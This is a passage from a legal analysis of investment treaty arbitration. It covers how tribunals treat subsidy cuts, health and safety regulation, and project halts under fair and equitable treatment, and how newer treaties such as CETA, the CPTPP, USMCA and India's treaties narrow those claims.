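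By May 2026 Spain had lost 27 of the 52 cases, according to Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez's *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (2026), though several awards were still under challenge. It has paid very little. Sánchez de la Cruz's *Vergüenza internacional* (2026) cites an index published in September 2026 that listed 25 unpaid Spanish awards worth more than $2 billion. That was the highest number for any country, one more than Venezuela, although Venezuela and Russia owe far larger sums. The investors counted 27 unpaid awards on October 21, 2026, and put the debt at about €1.75 billion, plus more than €595 million in financing and legal costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026).

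Spain made its first payment in June 2025, about €32 million on an award to the Japanese company JGC. EU law blocks the enforcement within the EU of awards to EU investors, and in October 2026 a Belgian court annulled a seizure a creditor had obtained against Spain, according to Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026). Creditors have done better outside the EU. A federal judge in Washington entered judgment for more than €106 million on another Japanese investor's award, as Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports.

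### Why a cut is not a halt

A cut lowers the income from an activity, while a halt ends the activity. Suppose that the state closes the invented plant after five years instead of repealing the tariff, and that the equipment has no resale value. An owner entitled to the tariff would lose €12.71 million, twice the loss from a repeal. An owner entitled only to a 7 percent return would lose €7.12 million, more than nine times as much as under the repeal, because the plant has no further income to bring it close to that return. The reasonable-return approach therefore gives little protection to a state that closes plants, although it does protect one that makes careful cuts.

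Halting a project also makes an expropriation claim more viable, since such claims usually fail when a government only cuts a subsidy. An owner who cannot show any promise about the tariff might still recover compensation for losing the plant altogether.

Losses are harder to estimate when a government halts a project before it opens. The Spanish plants were running, so experts could forecast their income from actual output. A project that never opened has no such record, and Eco Oro and Infinito won on liability but received no compensation. A promise may also be harder to find. Spain had to state a price and a period to offer a subsidy, and a tribunal could read both in the decree. A government that merely allows an activity usually doesn't say for how long.

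The state's reasons also tend to differ. Spain cut its tariffs to save money, and a government that promised to pay cannot easily defend itself by arguing that the payments turned out to be expensive. Governments more often halt an activity because they think it is dangerous, and arbitrators are much more reluctant to order compensation in those cases.

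## When general regulation defeats an expectation

An investor can prove that a state created an expectation and still lose, because the state may have been entitled to act anyway. Governments usually argue this when they change the rules for a whole industry. Tribunals often accept the argument, especially where the rules protect health, but they disagree about how closely to examine the government's reasons.

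### Weighing the expectation

The idea of weighing comes from Saluka v. Czech Republic (2006). In 1998 the Japanese group Nomura bought about 46 percent of IPB, one of four large Czech banks, and transferred the shares to Saluka, its Dutch subsidiary. All four banks had made many bad loans. The government helped the other three, in which it had kept large stakes, but not IPB. In June 2000 the central bank placed IPB under forced administration, and within days the administrator sold its business to one of the other three banks.

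The Saluka tribunal called investors' expectations the "dominant element" of FET (quoted in Zhu 2025, *Arbitrating Climate Transition*). But it held that an investor's own hopes cannot determine what a state owes, so a tribunal must weigh reasonable expectations against the state's legitimate interest in regulating. According to *Disentangling Legal Stability from Legitimate Expectations*, the tribunal thought an investor could expect the state's conduct to be in good faith, reasonably justified by public policy, and not manifestly inconsistent or discriminatory.

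The Czech Republic won on expropriation because the central bank had good regulatory reasons to take control of IPB, a failing bank. It lost on FET because, before the takeover, it had left IPB out of the aid without adequate reason and had not dealt fairly with attempts by IPB and Nomura to negotiate a rescue.

Chen Yu notes that tribunals have done this weighing in two ways. Some consider the state's need to regulate when they define what the investor could expect, while others accept the expectation first and then ask whether the change stayed within an acceptable margin. The first favors the state because the investor has to show that a reasonable company would not have foreseen such a measure, whereas under the second the state has to defend what it did.

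### Uruguay's two tobacco rules

The leading decision on health regulation is *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay* (ICSID, 2016). Two Swiss subsidiaries of Philip Morris and their Uruguayan company, Abal, used Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland to challenge two rules on cigarette packs.

In August 2008 the health ministry limited each cigarette brand to a single presentation. Abal could keep selling Marlboro Red but had to withdraw Marlboro Gold, Blue and Green. It stopped selling seven of its thirteen products, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018). Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild", and it argued that smokers still took some colors to mean a safer cigarette. In June 2009 a presidential decree enlarged the health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of each pack. The companies asked the tribunal to order Uruguay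 to withdraw both rules or pay at least $22.3 million.

The claimants said they had expected to keep using their brands, and had expected Uruguay to respect their intellectual property and restrict it only for a well-reasoned purpose. The tribunal found that Uruguay had made them no commitment. Trademark law applied to everyone, and in Uruguay it gave an owner the right to stop others from using a mark but no right against the state to use it. The tribunal held that general legislation does not create an expectation that the law will stay the same.

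The tribunal also said that makers of harmful products can have "no expectation that new and more onerous regulations will not be imposed". Given the worldwide concern about tobacco, it found, the companies could only have expected "progressively more stringent regulation". No other country had a single-presentation rule, but the tribunal held that the treaty does not prevent a state from being the first to adopt a measure.

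The finding about commitments could apply to any product, but the one about harmful products depends on what people knew at the time of the investment. The dangers of smoking had been well known for decades. The harmful-products finding would carry less weight against a company whose product seemed safe when it invested. Expecting stricter rules is also different from expecting a ban, and the tribunal noted that Uruguay had come nowhere near banning tobacco.

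### How far the tribunal deferred

The companies also called the rules arbitrary, arguing that Uruguay had adopted them without proper consideration or evidence that they would work. The tribunal used the International Court of Justice's demanding definition of arbitrariness, conduct that "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety". It also borrowed from the European Court of Human Rights the "margin of appreciation", the latitude that an international court leaves to national authorities, and said that arbitrators owe governments "great deference" on public health.

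This deference had three practical effects. Uruguay did not have to conduct its own studies, because it could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which it had joined. The tribunal considered this particularly important for a country with limited resources. It also declined to decide whether the single-presentation rule had worked, because the rule only had to be a reasonable attempt to address a real problem when Uruguay adopted it. Finally, it accepted that Uruguay could as easily have chosen 60 or 90 percent for the warnings, because the government had to set the figure somewhere.

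The companies lost every claim and had to pay the costs of the arbitration, plus $7 million toward Uruguay's legal expenses. Even so, the Harvard Law Review comment *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay* reports that the case cost Uruguay $2.6 million and that the government nearly relaxed both rules in 2010, after it received notice of the claim. A state that expects to win may still weaken a regulation if it cannot afford several years of litigation.

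### Born's dissent

Gary Born, the arbitrator the companies appointed, agreed with most of the award. He dissented on how Uruguay's courts handled the challenges to the larger warnings, and on the single-presentation rule, which he considered arbitrary and disproportionate.

Uruguay's stated aim was to stop packaging that misled smokers about harm. Born thought the evidence that colors misled anyone was weak, but he would have upheld a ban on color variants out of deference. The rule also prohibited seasonal designs, packs in another language and variants named for the number of cigarettes inside, though nobody had suggested that these deceived smokers. Yet it allowed a local competitor to sell similar-looking packs in light colors under different brand names. Uruguayan law already prohibited misleading packaging, so in Born's view the new rule added only a ban on packaging that was not misleading.

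Born also objected to how the ministry had made the rule, which it drafted between July 28 and August 1, 2008. He found no study, consultation with the industry or written record of internal discussion. Uruguay's officials testified that they had discussed the idea, but he thought real discussions would have left written records. He accepted that arbitrators should defer to a regulator's expertise, but saw no sign that the ministry had used its expertise in making this rule.

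Born's point about existing law is his weakest. Under a general ban on misleading packs, the ministry would have had to prove deception one design at a time, while manufacturers replaced each design it banned. A flat rule bans some designs that mislead no one, but it is far easier to enforce.

His point about expertise is stronger. The majority answered that Uruguay could rely on the international convention, but the convention does not mention a single-presentation rule, so it supports the aim much better than the method. The majority also mentioned the rule's "relatively minor impact" on Abal, which probably made the thin record easier to accept. The same record would have been a much weaker defense if the rule had closed the business.

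### Police powers

The expropriation claim failed because Abal was still making money. Its own experts said only that it would have made more without the rules. The tribunal added that Uruguay had used its police powers. The treaty's expropriation clause did not mention such powers, but the tribunal interpreted it in light of customary international law, which recognizes them. A state can rely on police powers if it acts in good faith to protect the public, does not discriminate and takes a proportionate measure.

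Chemtura v. Canada (2010) is closer to a halted project, because Canada prohibited the sale of lindane, an agricultural insecticide made by an American company. According to the ICSID award in the Uruguay case, the Chemtura tribunal found no expropriation because the regulator had acted within its mandate, without discrimination, and in response to growing awareness of lindane's dangers.

Some tribunals have looked only at the measure's effect on the owner. Investors often quote Santa Elena v. Costa Rica (2000), in which the tribunal said that a state must pay for expropriation even when it acts to protect the environment. However, Costa Rica had openly expropriated land for a national park, and the parties mainly disputed the price. The case therefore gives little guidance on when a regulation amounts to expropriation.

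Police powers do not automatically defeat an FET claim, as Eco Oro showed by losing on expropriation and winning on FET.

### Good faith and evidence

EDF v. Romania (2009) supplies a common test for arbitrary conduct. A British company ran duty-free shops at Romanian airports until the government ended the business with an emergency ordinance in 2002. Relying on an expert opinion by the legal scholar Christoph Schreuer, the tribunal described four kinds of arbitrary measure:

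- one that harms the investor without serving any apparent legitimate purpose
- one that rests on prejudice or personal preference instead of legal standards
- one that officials take for reasons other than those they give
- one that willfully disregards due process

The EDF tribunal found none of these, since it accepted that Romania was trying to fight smuggling and corruption. None of the four depends on whether the measure was wise, so a government will usually pass if it made an honest mistake, but not if it hid its real motive, as Mexico did in Tecmed.

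Philip Morris also alleged a hidden motive, claiming that Uruguay had enlarged the warnings to punish the industry after the local competitor introduced its substitute brands. The tribunal found that those brands had weakened the first rule and given the ministry a reason to do more. A hidden motive is therefore hard to prove when the measure also serves its stated purpose.

The evidence in the Uruguay case was unusually strong. The companies did not argue that any cigarette was safer than another, and the World Health Organization filed a brief supporting both rules. IISD asks whether a tribunal would defer as much where the science is less clear and no international convention exists. A tribunal that judges reasonableness at the date of the measure should not hold a state liable just because later research shows a smaller danger. But weak evidence justifies a pause more easily than a permanent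 ban. In Windstream, the tribunal accepted Ontario's moratorium but not the province's failure to resolve it.

### Unequal treatment

A public purpose is a poor defense if the state applies the rule unequally. In S.D. Myers v. Canada (2000), an American company wanted to take toxic waste from Canada to Ohio for treatment, and Canada closed the border to such exports for about sixteen months. The government cited health and the environment, but the tribunal found that it had mainly wanted to protect Canadian waste companies. The tribunal stressed that arbitrators should not second-guess governments, but Canada still had to pay about CAD 6 million.

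Unequal treatment is harder to identify when a state compensates some companies and not others. Alberta decided in 2015 to end coal power by 2030 and agreed to pay three local companies CAD 1.36 billion over fourteen years for their power plants. An American company that mined the coal got nothing. Zhu considers this lawful because Alberta distinguished between plants and mines, not between nationalities. The tribunal in Westmoreland v. Canada dismissed the American company's claim in 2022 for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the difference in treatment was lawful.

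Equal treatment offers foreign investors little protection when they have no local competitors. The German companies RWE and Uniper brought claims over a Dutch law that bans burning coal to generate electricity from 2030. RWE conceded that the law did not discriminate, at least in the sense that all the plant operators were foreign and the Netherlands had treated them equally badly.

### Proportionality

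In a full proportionality test, the tribunal asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure can achieve it, whether a less harmful measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the investor is excessive compared with the public benefit.

Arbitrators in the Spanish solar cases used these steps differently. In RWE v. Spain, the tribunal accepted that the 2013 cuts were suitable and necessary, but found the burden excessive because some plants would earn much less than the return the government had called reasonable. The PV Investors tribunal considered the alternatives and found nothing disproportionate. The RREEF tribunal refused to say whether Spain had better options.

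The availability of less harmful measures matters most when a state halts an activity. In the Dutch coal cases, the companies argued that the government could have spread emissions cuts across the energy sector or relied on the EU's emissions trading system. They also argued that closing efficient Dutch plants would increase electricity imports from dirtier ones. This last argument is hard for any government dealing with a global danger to answer, because one country's ban may only move the activity elsewhere. But if tribunals always accepted it, no state could act first. Neither case reached a decision on the merits.

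### Timing

Most regulation affects existing businesses, but that alone does not make it objectionably retroactive. Uruguay's rules reduced the value of old trademarks but applied only to cigarette packs sold after the rules took effect. Taking back something the investor has already earned is much harder to defend, as Spain found in RREEF.

Notice and a transition period help the state's case, because a company with time to adapt can recover some of its costs. The Netherlands argued that its coal operators had about ten years to adapt, could switch to other fuels, and should have foreseen limits on carbon dioxide as early as 2005. Uniper answered that the law would close its plant twenty-six years before the end of its forty-year life. Letting an owner use its plant for ten more years makes the treatment fairer, although it does not compensate the owner for the years it loses. A transition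 period should therefore count for more under FET than under expropriation, where the tribunal looks at how much value the owner has lost.

A government can also change a timetable it has announced. An announced closing date can give an investor something definite to rely on. When Westmoreland's predecessor bought its Alberta mines in 2013 and 2014, federal rules allowed coal plants to run for up to fifty years. The company said the province's later plan shortened the life of its mines by twenty-five years.

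A temporary measure is easier to defend. The S.D. Myers tribunal found no expropriation because closing the border had only delayed the company's business. But a short measure can still breach FET if the state acts for a bad reason, as Canada did in that case. Gradual measures can also amount to expropriation if together they destroy the investment.

### How large a change is too large

Tribunals decided many of the Spanish cases on the idea that investors may expect the state not to overhaul its legal framework, which also applies outside subsidies. In El Paso v. Argentina (2011), the tribunal said that no reasonable investor could expect the law to stay the same during a severe economic crisis, unless the state had made very specific commitments or completely changed the legal framework. It found that Argentina's measures, taken together, amounted to such a change. A tribunal hearing a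 claim against Italy in 2021 referred to "fundamental or radical modifications", and the Uruguay tribunal referred to an "acceptable margin of change".

*Disentangling Legal Stability from Legitimate Expectations* reports that the tribunal in RENERGY v. Spain (2022) tried to make this inquiry more systematic. The tribunal listed seven factors: the size of the change, its economic effect on investors, its abruptness, outside circumstances, the public interests involved, the state's past legislative practice and any assurances of stability. But it gave no formula for combining them. It accepted that Spain had legitimate aims and still found a breach, mainly because the change was fundamental.

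Zhu objects that this approach cannot work for coal. A phase-out is by definition a radical change, so every phase-out would fail a test based on the size of the change. The same objection applies to any ban. Size is a sensible measure for subsidy changes, because a government that needs to save money can choose a smaller cut. If an activity is too dangerous to continue, a smaller change may not solve the problem. The better questions are then whether the danger required a halt, and whether the state took reasonable care of those who had invested under the old rules.

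### Proposals for more deference

Chen Yu argues, partly from the wording of treaties, that legal changes should be judged without regard to investors' expectations. Tribunals in early cases such as Tecmed tied stability to expectations, but Chen Yu finds little support for this in the treaty texts. Philippe Sands, in his RENERGY dissent, similarly treated the Energy Charter Treaty's promise of stable conditions as separate from any expectation.

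Chen Yu would also replace full proportionality review with a check for good faith and reasonableness, partly because three temporary arbitrators see only the evidence two parties choose to present. The European Court of Human Rights also uses proportionality, but normally only after national courts have examined the case. Investment tribunals often have no national court record to work from.

This proposal could also help investors, because if stability is an independent duty, an investor can sue for breach of it without having been promised anything. States would benefit only if tribunals applied the lighter standard of review.

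Zhu proposes a two-step test for coal phase-outs. The tribunal first asks whether the state gave the investor a specific assurance, such as a stabilization clause, and if so, enforces it. Otherwise, the state wins unless it discriminated. Zhu argues that coal companies have long known about their effect on the climate, and that full compensation would encourage them to keep investing in coal. Zhu also relies on Parkerings and other cases in which tribunals expected investors in post-Soviet countries to anticipate new laws.

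The first step is the problem because Zhu would disregard public statements without a contractual character. RWE and Uniper relied on government reports that coal plants would be needed until 2050, and Uniper also said that ministers had met with it, sped up its permits and helped it get a grid connection. Under this rule, a government could do all of this to attract a plant and then close it without paying. The rule would be fairer if it also protected clear assurances made to a named company outside a contract, as many tribunals already do.

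### The 2025 climate opinion

In an advisory opinion on July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" and held that states have binding duties to act against it. Turmanauli and Louvet du Halgouët argue in *The Thin Line Between State Regulation and Investor Protection* (2026) that the opinion makes it harder for investors to call genuine climate measures arbitrary or unforeseeable.

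They argue that a company investing in a carbon-intensive industry after the opinion can expect much less stability. For earlier investments, they would look mainly at the host state's own law and policy, because several states had disputed before the court whether these duties existed or how far they extended. They also point out that the court left states free to choose how to comply, so a government cannot excuse an arbitrary or protectionist measure just by calling it climate policy.

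The Uruguay tribunal offers a model for using such duties. It doubted that Uruguay could invoke the tobacco convention to excuse a breach of its treaty with Switzerland, which had not joined the convention, but it used the convention to judge whether the rules were reasonable. Tribunals could use the climate opinion in the same way. The opinion does not settle who should pay, since a state may have a duty both to close a plant and to compensate the owner.

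### The investors' reply

Investors answer that too much deference leaves the treaty with no effect. RWE argued that if a state could avoid compensation by pursuing a political goal it had set for itself, expropriation clauses would contain a "self-judging and self-justifying exception". Treaties already require a lawful expropriation to serve a public purpose, and they still require compensation. RWE said it would be odd if the same purpose meant that no expropriation had happened.

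This reply is weaker against the Uruguay majority, which looked at the evidence for both rules and at their effect on the business. It is much stronger against Zhu's second step, under which a tribunal would not ask whether a nondiscriminatory ban was reasonable. If every operator is foreign, that step leaves investors who lack a specific assurance with almost no protection.

In Blusun v. Italy (2016), another renewable energy case, the tribunal said that a state that has made no specific commitment may change its subsidies, but should do so proportionately and with due regard for recipients who committed substantial resources under the earlier rules. Applied to a halted project, this compromise would let the government decide whether the activity is too dangerous, while the tribunal would examine how the government treated existing investors. Arbitrators would still disagree about what due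 regard requires, which is one reason some governments have started to write the limits into their treaties.

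## How treaty wording narrows or removes the claim

Dumberry quotes a typical short FET clause from a 2007 treaty between the Czech Republic and Bahrain, under which investments "shall at all times be accorded fair and equitable treatment". Governments have since written much longer clauses. The OECD's *Designs of “fair and equitable treatment” provisions in recent investment treaties* (2025) describes two main designs, one that limits FET to the minimum standard of treatment and another that lists the kinds of conduct that breach it. Some treaties of both designs add that changing the law, disappointing an investor or ending a subsidy is not in itself a breach.

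### The NAFTA governments' interpretation

By the summer of 2001, Mexico and Canada had lost NAFTA cases to Metalclad and S.D. Myers, respectively. NAFTA promised treatment in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment", and a tribunal could read those last words as adding to the ordinary rules. On July 31, the trade ministers of the three NAFTA countries ruled out that reading in the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). They declared that the clause requires no more than the customary minimum standard, and that breaching another part of NAFTA, or another treaty, does not establish a breach of the clause.

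Under NAFTA, such interpretations bind tribunals, so the ministers could narrow the promise of fair and equitable treatment without amending the treaty. An investor with a claim already under way could fairly argue that this amended the treaty in effect. But according to Dumberry, every later NAFTA tribunal applied the minimum standard, and most treated an investor's expectation only as a factor in deciding whether the state had acted arbitrarily or denied due process.

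The NAFTA ministers' 2001 interpretation did not mention expectations or say what customary international law requires, and some tribunals regarded that law as evolving. Bilcon and Windstream both won their claims after the interpretation was issued. In later treaties, governments have addressed expectations explicitly.

### CETA's list and the specific representation

The European Union and Canada signed their trade agreement, CETA, in 2016. In Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, the FET article lists the conduct that counts as a breach:

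- denial of justice
- a fundamental breach of due process
- manifest arbitrariness
- targeted discrimination on grounds such as gender, race or religious belief
- abusive treatment, such as coercion or harassment

Defeating an expectation is not on the list of breaches, though the parties can add to the list by agreement. A separate paragraph lets a tribunal consider whether the state "made a specific representation to an investor to induce a covered investment". The representation must have created a legitimate expectation that the investor relied on in deciding to make or maintain the investment, and that the state then frustrated. The words "or maintain" help a company that stayed because of a later promise, as Tecmed's company did.

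It is unclear how much such a representation adds. A tribunal might decide that breaking a specific promise is itself arbitrary. The draft interpretation that the CETA Joint Committee (2024) published before adopting it is stricter. It treats the list as exhaustive and a representation only as a factor in finding one of the listed breaches. The representation must also be specific, unambiguous and suitably formal, such as a written statement from the competent authority. The statements federal officials made to Metalclad might well fail that test.

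The draft also defines a measure as manifestly arbitrary when it evidently has no rational connection to a legitimate policy objective. Under that definition, even a formal promise does little to help an investor, because a sensible safety rule is still rational if it breaks a promise. The promise may still help to prove bias if officials abandoned it and could not explain why. An investor who complains only that the government changed its mind would probably lose under CETA, but Tecmed would probably have won, because Mexico used a list of permit breaches to hide a political decision.

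These are predictions, because as of November 2023 Dumberry knew of no award interpreting a list like CETA's. CETA's investor protections also need ratification by every EU member state, and the EU and Canada left them out when they began applying the rest of the agreement in 2017.

### When defeating an expectation is not enough

*Chapter 9 Investment* of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), as published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), ties FET to the minimum standard. It also provides that the "mere fact" that a state acts inconsistently with an investor's expectations is not a breach, even if the investment loses value as a result.

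The word "mere" leaves room for a claim based on a defeated expectation combined with something more serious, such as gross unfairness. Tribunals applying the minimum standard had generally required this combination already. Even the Eco Oro majority required it, and could have reached the same result if the treaty had contained this sentence. Inside Trade's *TPP Investment Language Aims To Tighten Standard For MST Breach* (2015) reported that some experts expected the new wording to have minimal impact on tribunals. They were probably right about clauses tied to the minimum standard. The same sentence would matter far more in an autonomous FET clause, where many tribunals have treated a defeated expectation as close to sufficient.

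The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada) replaced NAFTA in 2020 and contains the same sentence, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. The bigger change is that it restricts who may bring a claim. Apart from older NAFTA claims, only US investors with claims against Mexico and Mexican investors with claims against the United States can use arbitration. Most of them can claim only for discrimination or direct expropriation, according to a summary by the Embassy of Mexico. Chambers and Partners' *USMCA Chapter 14* points out that they cannot arbitrate a breach of FET.

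Investors keep the full set of claims if they hold certain government contracts in oil and gas, power generation, telecommunications, transportation or infrastructure. Opportimes' *64 frequently asked questions about the USMCA* describes the contract as only the "access key" to arbitration, so the investor can also complain about treatment that did not breach the contract. Investors without such a contract must first spend 30 months in the local courts.

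Mexico and the United States therefore still owe fair treatment to each other's investors, but most of those investors cannot enforce it. This arrangement could last another decade. The United States declined to extend the agreement in July 2026, which leaves it in force until 2036, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026).

### Clauses on ending a subsidy

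Under the CPTPP, a state does not breach FET merely by ending, reducing or not renewing a subsidy, even if the investor suffers a loss. That rule has no exception for a subsidy the state promised to keep. The treaty's expropriation article is more generous to investors. Under it, a cut alone is not an expropriation if the state had made no specific commitment "under law or contract" to maintain the subsidy, or if the cut follows the subsidy's own terms.

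CETA applies a formula like this to FET as well, so a recipient with a specific commitment keeps its claim. The Italian solar producers would have a good argument under it because they had signed contracts. The Spanish producers would again have to argue that a decree can be a specific commitment under law.

Another CETA paragraph goes further by allowing a state to stop a subsidy, without compensating the recipient, when its international obligations to the other party require it or when a court or other competent authority orders it. If Romania's treaty with Sweden had contained such a paragraph, much of the Micula case would have depended on whether an EU authority had ordered Romania to withdraw the incentives.

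The USMCA's FET article has no subsidy paragraph. Such paragraphs in other treaties cover only the withdrawal of support, so they are no defense for a state that closes the project itself.

### India drops the phrase

India spent the past decade terminating and renegotiating its treaties after several investors had sued it, some very successfully. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) explains that India's recent treaties omit the words "fair and equitable treatment". They instead prohibit denial of justice, fundamental breaches of due process, targeted discrimination and manifestly abusive treatment. India's treaty with the United Arab Emirates has been in force since August 31, 2024, according to the Indian Department of Economic Affairs' *Bilateral Investment Promotion and Protection Agreement (BIPA)*. It also has a "mere fact" sentence about expectations, which covers every obligation in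 the treaty, whereas the CPTPP's covers only FET.

India's treaty with Israel took effect on July 4, 2026. *The New India-Israel Bilateral Investment Treaty Enters into Force* (2026), by the Israeli law firm Gornitzky, compares it with the 1996 treaty it replaced, whose general FET clause arguably protected legitimate expectations. The new treaty instead lists prohibited conduct. Its list resembles the one in India's other recent treaties but adds "manifestly arbitrary treatment", which could help an investor facing an irrational ban. However, WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026) quotes the words that follow, "such as coercion, duress and harassment", and a government will argue that these examples limit the clause to similar conduct.

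The treaty's exclusions may matter more than the list. WilmerHale notes that the treaty does not cover subsidies, taxes or measures by local governments. A company in Metalclad's position could not bring a claim over the town council's refusal of its permit. The treaty also bars claims financed by a third party, which made up about 16 percent of the ICSID cases registered between 2022 and 2025. A company left without income by a halt may not survive long enough to bring a treaty claim, because investors must first start proceedings in the host state's courts or agencies within a year, normally pursue them for at least three years, and then spend six months trying to settle.

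### One closed plant under four wordings

Suppose a foreign company wants to build a plant to store and blend industrial chemicals. The responsible minister tells the company in writing that the plant may run for the full 20 years of its permit if it meets the permit's conditions. The company builds the plant. Six years later, after an explosion at a similar plant abroad, the national parliament bans such plants within five kilometers of homes. The law applies to domestic and foreign owners alike, and gives them a year's notice and no compensation.

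| Wording | Weight of the minister's letter | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Older autonomous FET clause | Can be the main basis of the claim | That the closure was disproportionate, or that the state took too little care of existing owners |
| CETA | A factor in finding a listed breach | That the ban had no rational connection to safety, or that bias explained it |
| CPTPP | Evidence of unfairness | That the state's conduct as a whole was grossly unfair or arbitrary |
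| India-Israel treaty | None stated | Manifest arbitrariness or abuse, normally after three years of local proceedings |

The company has a realistic claim only under the older clause. The letter named the project, came from the right official and addressed the issue that mattered. Safety is a serious defense, but a tribunal could ask whether stronger tanks or a longer transition would have been enough. With only its permit and no letter, the company would probably lose unless the evidence of danger was very weak.

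Under the other three wordings, the company would probably lose even with the letter, because a ban that follows an explosion is obviously connected to safety. But if the ministry had urged the company to expand while secretly drafting the ban, a CPTPP tribunal might find the ministry's conduct grossly unfair. If parliament had drawn the five-kilometer line to catch this plant and spare a local rival, the company would have a good argument under all four wordings. An American company with such a plant in Mexico could not bring the FET claim under the USMCA, because chemical storage is not one of the five sectors.

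The newer treaties also restrict claims for expropriation, which might otherwise seem a better route because the plant can no longer operate. Under CETA's expropriation annex, published by Global Affairs Canada, a nondiscriminatory safety measure is not an indirect expropriation unless its impact is so severe, given its purpose, that it appears "manifestly excessive". The company would argue that closing a modern plant because an old one exploded abroad is manifestly excessive. An ordinary American investor in Mexico could not make this argument, because it can claim only for direct expropriation, and here the state has not taken the plant.

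### Essential security

Many treaties let a state protect its essential security interests even where it would otherwise be in breach. The most important question is who decides whether a measure was necessary. The tribunal decides if the exception covers measures "necessary" for security, but the state decides if it covers measures that the state "considers necessary", which lawyers call a self-judging exception.

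Two tribunals applied exceptions that were not self-judging to the same Indian decision. Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, had leased satellite spectrum from the state-owned company Antrix. In 2011 the government cited security and had Antrix annul the lease. Deutsche Telekom claimed under India's treaty with Germany, and Mauritian shareholders brought CC/Devas v. India under the treaty with Mauritius. According to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, the Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected India's security defense. The Devas tribunal accepted it in part, attributing 60 percent of the termination to security and reducing the damages. Dumberry lists awards of $93.3 million to Deutsche Telekom and $100 million in Devas, but the effect of the defense can't be calculated from these sums because the claimants owned different stakes.

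The wording explains some of the difference. The German treaty covered restrictions only to the extent necessary for security, while the Mauritian treaty covered action directed to protecting it, which is easier for a state to show. Dividing the decision by percentage is a sensible way to treat a government with mixed motives, but the figure can't be very precise.

India has since signed a treaty with Israel whose security exception is self-judging, and an annex prevents tribunals from reviewing its use, according to Gornitzky. The CPTPP and the USMCA also have self-judging exceptions, but unless a treaty bars such review, a tribunal can normally still review whether the state invoked the exception in good faith. CETA's exception is self-judging too, but the CETA Joint Committee describes it as covering action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", which would not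 include closing the chemical plant. Under the India-Israel treaty, a government could call the same closure a security measure, and the company might have no way to challenge that claim.

A state can also win when a tribunal does review its reasons. In Global Telecom v. Canada (2020), the tribunal deferred heavily to a national security decision that stopped a foreign company from converting its shares in a Canadian joint venture into voting shares.

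Huawei v. Sweden could clarify how far such deference extends. Sweden excluded the Chinese equipment maker from its 5G networks in 2020, and Huawei filed an ICSID claim under the China-Sweden treaty in January 2022. In 2026, White & Case still described the proceedings as under way.

### Exceptions that may not remove the duty to pay

Governments copied many of the general exceptions in investment treaties from trade agreements. A typical exception provides that nothing in the treaty prevents a state from taking measures necessary to protect health or the environment. This normally decides a trade dispute, because the complaining country wants the measure withdrawn. But an investor wants money, so a tribunal can let the state keep its measure and still order it to pay, as the Eco Oro majority was prepared to do.

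States have a good objection to this reading. An investment treaty would not stop them from protecting health even without an exception, so an exception that only confirms this would achieve nothing. The Devas tribunal's approach supports them, because the tribunal reduced damages to the extent that the security exception applied. Investors can respond that governments know how to exclude compensation when they mean to, as the EU and Canada did for certain subsidies.

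India has used more direct language in joint declarations on older treaties. The OECD quotes a 2018 declaration with Colombia, under which FET "does not require compensation" for measures that further public policy objectives, including health and the environment. India agreed on similar wording with Bangladesh in 2017. This wording protects a state that wants to close a dangerous plant without paying compensation much better than a general exception does. It is also much harder on the plant's owner, who could lose everything to a reasonable law that mainly benefits other people.

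The CPTPP has a weaker provision that lets states adopt health and environmental measures "otherwise consistent" with the investment chapter, so it does not excuse measures that breach the chapter.

### Why the older treaties still matter

Governments can rewrite a treaty only with the other party's consent, and they have mostly done so one treaty at a time. The new treaty between India and Israel, for example, covers about $360 million of investment. Most FET clauses are still broad and make no reference to international law. Terminating a treaty does not quickly end a government's obligations either. India terminated its 1996 treaty with Israel in 2017, but according to Gornitzky, investments made before then seem to have kept their protection until the new treaty replaced the old one. A joint declaration is quicker than a new treaty, but both governments still have to agree to it.

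Many treaties also contain a most-favored-nation clause, in which the host state promises to treat the investor at least as well as investors from any other country. Investors have used such clauses to claim the broader FET promise in one of the host state's other treaties. CETA blocks this by providing that obligations in other treaties do not in themselves count as treatment, and India and Israel left the clause out of their treaty. The CPTPP's clause excludes only dispute procedures, so an investor could at least attempt the argument, subject to the exceptions each country has listed.

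More simply, a company can avoid the newer wording by owning the project through a subsidiary in a country whose treaty with the host state still has the old wording. CETA and the India-Israel treaty require a company to have substantial business activities in its home country. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, complained in a joint briefing that CETA leaves tribunals to define that phrase. The requirement also only keeps shell companies from using the new treaty, and does not stop a real investor from using an older one through a subsidiary elsewhere.

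A company that wants to hold its project through a country with a more favourable treaty must normally do so before a specific dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris Asia restructured too late. Large investors with good lawyers often choose their holding companies at the outset, so the new wording probably affects smaller companies most. A government planning a halt has to check every treaty that covers a company in the project's ownership chain. An owner with no usable treaty must rely on the courts.

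## What national and European courts protect

A foreign company that can bring a claim under a treaty can often also sue in the national courts. A national judge has a harder decision than an arbitrator, who normally just awards money.

A court can order the government to keep its promise, so that the plant stays open or the subsidy continues, but then one official's promise binds a later government that may consider the plant dangerous. A court can instead require a fair procedure, such as consultation or advance notice, and leave the government free to reach the same decision afterward. This does little for a company that has already spent its money. Or a court can let the halt stand and award compensation, which protects the investor at the expense of taxpayers who may never have wanted the project.

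### England: promises to a few people

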